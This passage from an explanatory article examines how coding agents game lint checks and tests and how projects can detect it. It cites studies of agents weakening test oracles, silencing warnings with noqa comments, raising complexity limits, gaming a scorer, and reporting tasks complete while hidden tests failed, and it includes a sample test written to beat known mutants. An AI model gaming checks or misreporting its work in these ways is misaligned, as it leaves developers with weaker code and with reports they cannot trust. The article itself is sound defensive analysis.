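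The comparison has weaknesses. Parris designed the scanner to find the pattern that the hypothesis predicts. The headline figures combine the scanner's checks, so they do not measure the rate of broad handlers alone. The scanner also counts every hit separately, so a few bad files can raise the average. In the earlier comparison, the human files came from projects with no commits after 2021, and the AI files came from recent pull requests. Coding habits and the kinds of programs people write had changed in between. A file from an agent's pull request may also contain older code that a person wrote.

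Parris acknowledges that a flagged pattern is not always a fault. When a language model reviewed code for the same problems, it reported one finding for every 44 from the scanner. Parris thinks the reviewing model has the same habit of playing down failure, but the scanner may equally have flagged a lot of harmless code. Only checking the findings by hand could distinguish between the two explanations. The result is a reason to look for silent failures in agents' code, but the factor of 1.80 deserves little weight.

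### Why these rates are far below the laboratory rates

In the experiments with contradictory tests, some models took shortcuts in 76% or even 86% of runs, while only 0.79% of the tests modified with agents' help lost their oracle. The denominators differ because the experiments included only runs in which the agent could not pass honestly, while Milanese and colleagues counted all modified tests, most of which were probably changed for an ordinary reason, such as a renamed function.

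Roughly speaking, an edit appears among the 0.79% only if four things happen: the agent is under pressure to weaken the test, it gives in, it removes the whole oracle, and the edit survives until the merge. The observed rate is the product of the four shares. These invented figures show how different situations can lead to almost the same result:

| | Rare pressure, frequent gaming | Common pressure, rare gaming |
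|---|---|---|
| Modified tests where the agent is under pressure | 5% | 40% |
| Agent weakens the test when under pressure | 60% | 5% |
| Weakened test loses its whole oracle | 30% | 50% |
| Edit survives until the merge | 80% | 80% |
| Observed rate | 0.72% | 0.80% |

An agent told to clear exception flags in tests would be a serious risk in the first column and would seldom do harm in the second. The count from merged pull requests is consistent with both. That count also includes test oracles lost through honest mistakes and harmless refactoring, so gaming would account for a smaller share of it in either column.

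The laboratory agents also worked alone, whereas for much of the work behind these pull requests, a developer chose the task and could step in. The mix of models differed too, and models vary widely. Two recent Claude models, for example, took no shortcuts on the contradictory tests. None of these studies measured how often agents in real projects face a flag or a test that they can't satisfy honestly, which researchers would need to know to connect the two kinds of evidence.

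## Checks that reveal a change in what tests accept

Pull-request counts can show that a test still has an oracle, but not which faulty programs the oracle rejects. Developers can find that out by running the test on programs known to be wrong, which mutation testing automates. A tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests on each changed copy, or mutant. A mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if they all pass. A surviving mutant points to a fault that the test suite would miss.

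### Mutation scores for the six edits

The three faulty versions of `load_config` in the worked example (the `TypeError` bug, the lenient version and the plain `ValueError`) can serve as mutants. The mutation score is the share of mutants that a test kills:

| Test | BLE001 flag | Correct program | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Passes | 1 of 3 |
| 1. `except ConfigError` | No | Passes | 3 of 3 |
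| 2. Long tuple | No | Passes | 1 of 3 |
| 3. `suppress(Exception)` | No | Passes | 0 of 3 |
| 4. `noqa` comment | No | Passes | 1 of 3 |
| 5. `match=".*"` | No | Passes | 1 of 3 |
| 6. Test deleted | No | Passes | 0 of 3 |

All six edits have the same flag count and test results, but their mutation scores differ. Catching only `ConfigError` made the test stricter. The tuple, the comment and the pattern made no difference on these mutants, while `suppress` and deletion made the test less strict.

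Comparison with the original test is essential, because a score of 1 of 3 could come from a good test that an agent weakened or a poor one that it left unchanged. High scores can also mislead, because tests that kill many mutants may add little to what other tests already catch. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), the tests that agents wrote or changed killed 68.1% of 1,962 mutants, but only 5.2% of the mutants were killed by these tests and missed by both the project's earlier tests and the benchmark's held-out tests.

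Mutation testing helps less when the agent edits the program instead of a test. If an agent narrows the handler in `start_server` and the same tests pass before and after, no test distinguishes the two versions, and generating more mutants won't show which one is right.

### Tests that pass on an empty function

The simplest kind of mutation test uses one mutant, a function with its body removed. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) used this to grade agents on 90 test-writing tasks from open-source projects. The agent's tests had to pass on the working code and fail when a stub that does nothing replaced the code under test.

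One task concerned `handle_mail_rule`, a function that processes incoming mail in the document archive paperless-ngx. The mutant's body was just `return 0`. GPT-5.4 wrote a test with messages the program had already seen, and asserted that the result was 0, that a call counter was 0 and that the mailbox still held two messages. All three assertions also hold for a function that only returns 0, so the mutant passed the test. The reference tests used cases where the function has to act, such as deleting messages so that the mailbox goes from three messages to one.

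GPT-5.4's test might catch a program that processes the same mail twice, but it can't show that the function ever processes any mail. Raghavendra and colleagues found the same pattern in other failures by the best models, whose tests covered a lot of code but checked it with weak assertions.

People write weak tests as well. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which analysed more than 200,000 files, found that agents and humans wrote strong and weak assertions in roughly the same proportions. For *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (2026), Pasternak, Langley and colleagues deleted the tests of 240 projects and had three agents write new ones. On average, the agents' suites killed more mutants than the human ones, but the lead was smaller on larger projects, where Codex's suites only matched the human ones.

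Pasternak and colleagues also read the records of 675 Codex runs. In 75 of them (11.1%), the agent kept a faulty oracle. Some agents weakened an assertion until it no longer checked the intended property, and others let the test accept whatever the program returned for malformed input. The lenient `load_config` would pass a test of the second kind.

### Choosing and running the mutants

Replacing `load_config` with an empty function would expose the `suppress` edit, because the original test rejects a return value of `None` and the edited test accepts it. This check would not distinguish the test with `except ConfigError` from the one with the `noqa` comment, since both reject the empty function. A stub that raises `NotImplementedError` would distinguish them, because `except Exception` catches that error and `except ConfigError` doesn't.

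The choice of mutants can therefore decide the result. Adding a mutant that raises `KeyError` lifts the tuple's score to 2 of 4, while the original test gets 1 of 4, so the tuple looks like an improvement. General-purpose tools may not produce any of these mutants. Pasternak and colleagues list flipped comparisons, swapped plus and minus signs, negated conditions and changed numbers as examples of their mutations, and `load_config` contains nothing that these would change. A tool for exception rules would have to change the exception class a function raises, or replace a `raise` with a `return`.

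A language model could also look for suitable mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a prompt that gives a model the tests and has it identify what they fail to check, then plan a minimal fault they would miss. For a lint edit, the model could instead receive the old and new versions of a test and look for a program that only one version accepts.

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program. If `load_config` called `open(path, "r")`, removing the `"r"` would change nothing, because reading is the default. No correct test can kill an equivalent mutant, so a perfect score may be impossible. This matters less when comparing two versions of a test, because the mutant survives both.

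Mutation testing can be slow. Suppose a cleanup touches 80 tests and the tool makes 120 mutants for each. Running each test against its mutants before and after the edit takes 19,200 runs, or more than five hours at one second per run. Parallel runs are faster, but *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) warns that mutations on the same git branch can interfere with each other. Setup can also fail. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* lost 115 of 387 tasks at its first validity check, mostly because of differences in the software environment.

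None of these studies applied mutation testing to lint cleanup. The scores for the six edits come from one small example with well-chosen mutants, so they show that the method can work but don't measure how often it would catch a bad edit in practice.

### Counting suppressions alongside flags

A check that takes much less work is to add the number of suppressions to the number of flags. A `noqa` comment then leaves the total unchanged, because it removes one flag and adds one suppression.

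A plain flag count can miss suppressed warnings. *Codified-guidance-is-insufficient*, a note from one author's audit of AI-assisted projects, reports that a project called pollypm had enabled BLE001 but silenced it with 1,066 `noqa` comments. The note doesn't establish how many of the handlers were faulty, or whether agents or people wrote the comments.

Among the six edits, this check catches only the comment, and the other five bring the total to zero. A strict target for suppressions could push an agent to replace an explicit comment with `match=".*"`, which is harder to find. Some suppressions are correct, and when Joos and colleagues checked their agent's decisions, most were. A sudden rise in the count is therefore a good reason to look at the comments, but zero is a bad target. The count should include settings that silence a rule for whole files, or an agent can move its suppressions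 there.

### Reviewing test edits apart from program edits

When an agent changes a program and its tests together, a passing run shows only that the two new versions agree. A developer can separate them by also running the old tests on the new program and the new tests on the old program. In the `start_server` example, an agent narrowed the handler and then rewrote the test for a missing file:

| Test for a missing file | Old handler | Narrowed handler |
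|---|---|---|
| Old test: expects default settings | Passes | Fails |
| New test: expects `FileNotFoundError` | Fails | Passes |

The usual test runs show only the two passes. From either failure, a reviewer could tell that the agent had reversed a requirement instead of tidying a handler. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the new requirement is right, because a deliberate change in behaviour produces the same pattern.

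These extra runs don't reveal a test that has only become weaker. After the `suppress` edit, both versions of the test pass on the correct program, so nothing fails. To catch the weakening, reviewers would need to use mutants or read the test edit separately from the hundreds of program changes around it. The argument for separate review comes only from the reasoning in the table, since the studies discussed here didn't measure whether it catches more weakened tests.

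### Reading the rules from the base branch

An agent can also change the rules. In the developer's account of maintainability sensors, agents often raised the complexity limit instead of simplifying the code. A project can prevent this by checking each pull request against the rules in the base branch, the version of the code that the pull request would modify.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a review system that reads both its rules and the instructions for its reviewing agents from the base branch, so an author can't weaken them in the change under review. If the rules are missing, the check fails, because a review with no rules would approve every change.

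This is one practitioner's account of her own system, and it includes no count of the bad changes the arrangement stopped. The mechanism is simple enough to assess without one, but it covers only rules kept in separate files. A `noqa` comment is in the code itself, so Ruff would honour it under the base branch's settings too. Those settings also wouldn't catch an edit that follows a poor rule exactly, as the long tuple does.

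### Rules that inspect what a handler does

A structural rule could check a handler's body more closely than BLE001 does and flag any handler that doesn't re-raise the exception, log it at a level operators see, or include it in the function's result. This rule would flag `start_server`, which drops the exception and uses default settings, but would accept the deployment check that puts the error in its reply. A second rule could automatically enforce Ubuntu's written ban on catching `TypeError`, which would flag the long tuple.

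*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested executable rules in general, using a system that turns the sentences in a project's instruction file into programs that inspect code and commands. An agent running GPT-5.2 attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. With the instruction file alone, 67.0% of its patches broke no rules. When the checks also reported violations and let the agent correct them, this rose to 88.3%. With feedback from a reviewing model, it was 50.3%, lower than with the file alone.

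The same checks supplied the feedback and scored the result, so the increase partly measures how well the agent satisfied those particular checks. People examined 384 of the violations that the checks had reported in existing code and judged 82.8% to be real. An agent that acts on every report would therefore sometimes change code that was fine.

Following the rules was also a weak indicator of whether a patch worked. Of the 265 patches that broke no rule, 109 (41%) failed the benchmark's functional tests. The checks did not appear to hurt correctness, since the agent solved 57.3% of the tasks with them and 53.0% without. Sharma combines the results for many kinds of rule, so they don't show how well a rule about exception handlers would work.

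An agent can game a structural rule like any other code-shape rule, for example by storing the exception in a field that nobody reads. Checking the handler more closely can still help, because an edit that satisfies the rule by accident is then more likely to pass the error on.

### Stating the purpose in a rules file

A project can also tell the agent what its handlers are for. One added sentence stopped the cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment, but agents often don't follow written instructions. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined 4,550 pull requests and found that agents ignored explicit logging instructions 67% of the time. Only 4.7% of the pull requests had such instructions.

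An agent that follows a rules file closely can do harm too. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word file on four coding agents, having published the hypotheses and analysis code in advance. The agents worked on small web applications, which Dhuri graded with hidden tests:

| Agent | Hidden tests passed without the file | Hidden tests passed with the file |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% |
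| All four agents | 98.2% | 90.9% |

The other three agents' results each changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. A neutral file of about the same length didn't hurt Codex's results, so the rules themselves caused the problem. One rule required an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request, for anything a caller might retry, such as webhooks and payment calls. Another told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. Codex required the key on routes whose tasks hadn't mentioned it, and the hidden tests failed because they didn't send one.

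Codex's own tests passed, but in 11 of its 36 steps it reported the task complete while fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Those 11 steps come from only four applications because later steps inherited the mistake. Each combination of agent, application and file ran only once. Dhuri acknowledges that Codex's interpretation of the tasks was defensible and that the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's own.

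The experiment couldn't show whether the file prevents bugs, because agents produced none of the kinds Dhuri looked for, with or without it. It didn't involve lint rules either. But a strict reading could cause similar trouble with handlers. An agent told that errors must always reach the operator might remove the fallback from a desktop program that should start without a settings file. A sentence about the particular handler, such as "a new installation has no settings file and must still start", makes that mistake less likely and gives a reviewer something definite to test.

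### Whether every added check is another proxy

All these checks are proxies, and an agent can game them just as it can game a flag count. Jarmak describes a scorer that rewarded agents for finding all the relevant files in a repository, so an agent could get a perfect score by returning every file. Jarmak withdrew the scorer after a day and switched the default to one that also penalises irrelevant files, but notes that agents could find ways to exploit that too.

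The theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports the objection, since it rules out a useful proxy that is safe against every possible policy. As Jarmak points out, however, it doesn't say how hard a particular agent would find it to exploit a particular check. That depends on whether the agent can see or edit the check, and on how much work it takes to get round it:

| Check | Can the agent see it? | Can the agent change its result without improving the code? | An easy way round it |
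|---|---|---|---|
| Flag count | Yes | Yes, with comments or settings | Add `noqa` |
| Flags plus suppressions | Yes | Yes, with other empty edits | Add `match=".*"` |
| Rules from the base branch | Yes | Not by editing the rules | Follow a poor rule exactly |
| Old tests on the new program | Yes | Not by editing the tests | Weaken a test and leave the program alone |
| Structural handler rule | Yes | Yes, with a token use of the exception | Store the exception where nobody reads it |
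| Hidden mutants | No | Only by guessing the mutants | Reject a few likely faults by name |

The table assumes the checks run where the agent can't access them. If the agent can edit the script that runs the mutants, hiding the mutants doesn't protect the check.

An agent that knew the three `load_config` mutants could beat them with this test:

```python
def test_rejects_malformed_file():
    with pytest.raises(Exception, match=r".*") as caught:
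        load_config("broken.json")
    assert caught.type not in (TypeError, ValueError)
```

The test accepts the correct program, kills all three mutants and triggers none of the flags discussed here. It still accepts a version that raises `KeyError`, so it isn't the test callers need. But it is longer than `pytest.raises(ConfigError)` and takes at least as much thought to write, and more if the agent has to guess the mutants. A proxy can be useful even if it can be gamed. It helps if the intended edit is the easiest one that passes, which was not true of the flag count or the visible tests.

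Hiding the mutants also hides the survivors, which are good guidance for an agent trying to write better tests. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, gave a model the mutants that an initial suite had missed in four Python modules. The model's new tests killed 78% of them on average. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) marks surviving mutants on the lines of code they affect and has an agent strengthen the assertions.

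However, tests written to kill known mutants can become too strict. A test that requires the exact error message would kill the `TypeError` version of `load_config`, but it would also reject a harmless rewording. To guard against this kind of problem, *LoLBench* (2026) audited each test that models added to its benchmark and discarded those that depended on a program's internal names. The share of mutants killed rose from 61% to 96%. A project could show the agent one set of mutants as guidance and judge its tests independently with another.

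Combining checks into a single score can hide a weakened test. Suppose an agent gains one point for each flag it clears and loses one for each mutant that a test no longer kills. The `suppress` edit then scores zero, the same as leaving the code alone, even though it removes the test's oracle. If the project instead rejects any edit that reduces the number of mutants killed, clearing the flag can't make up for the loss.

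Retries can undo much of this separation. Jarmak warns that a pipeline that discards suspicious runs until one looks clean selects for runs that escape detection, even if the model never sees the verdict. Letting an agent resubmit a test until it passes the hidden-mutant check creates the same kind of selection. A project can limit these retries by sending the edit to a person after one or two rejections.
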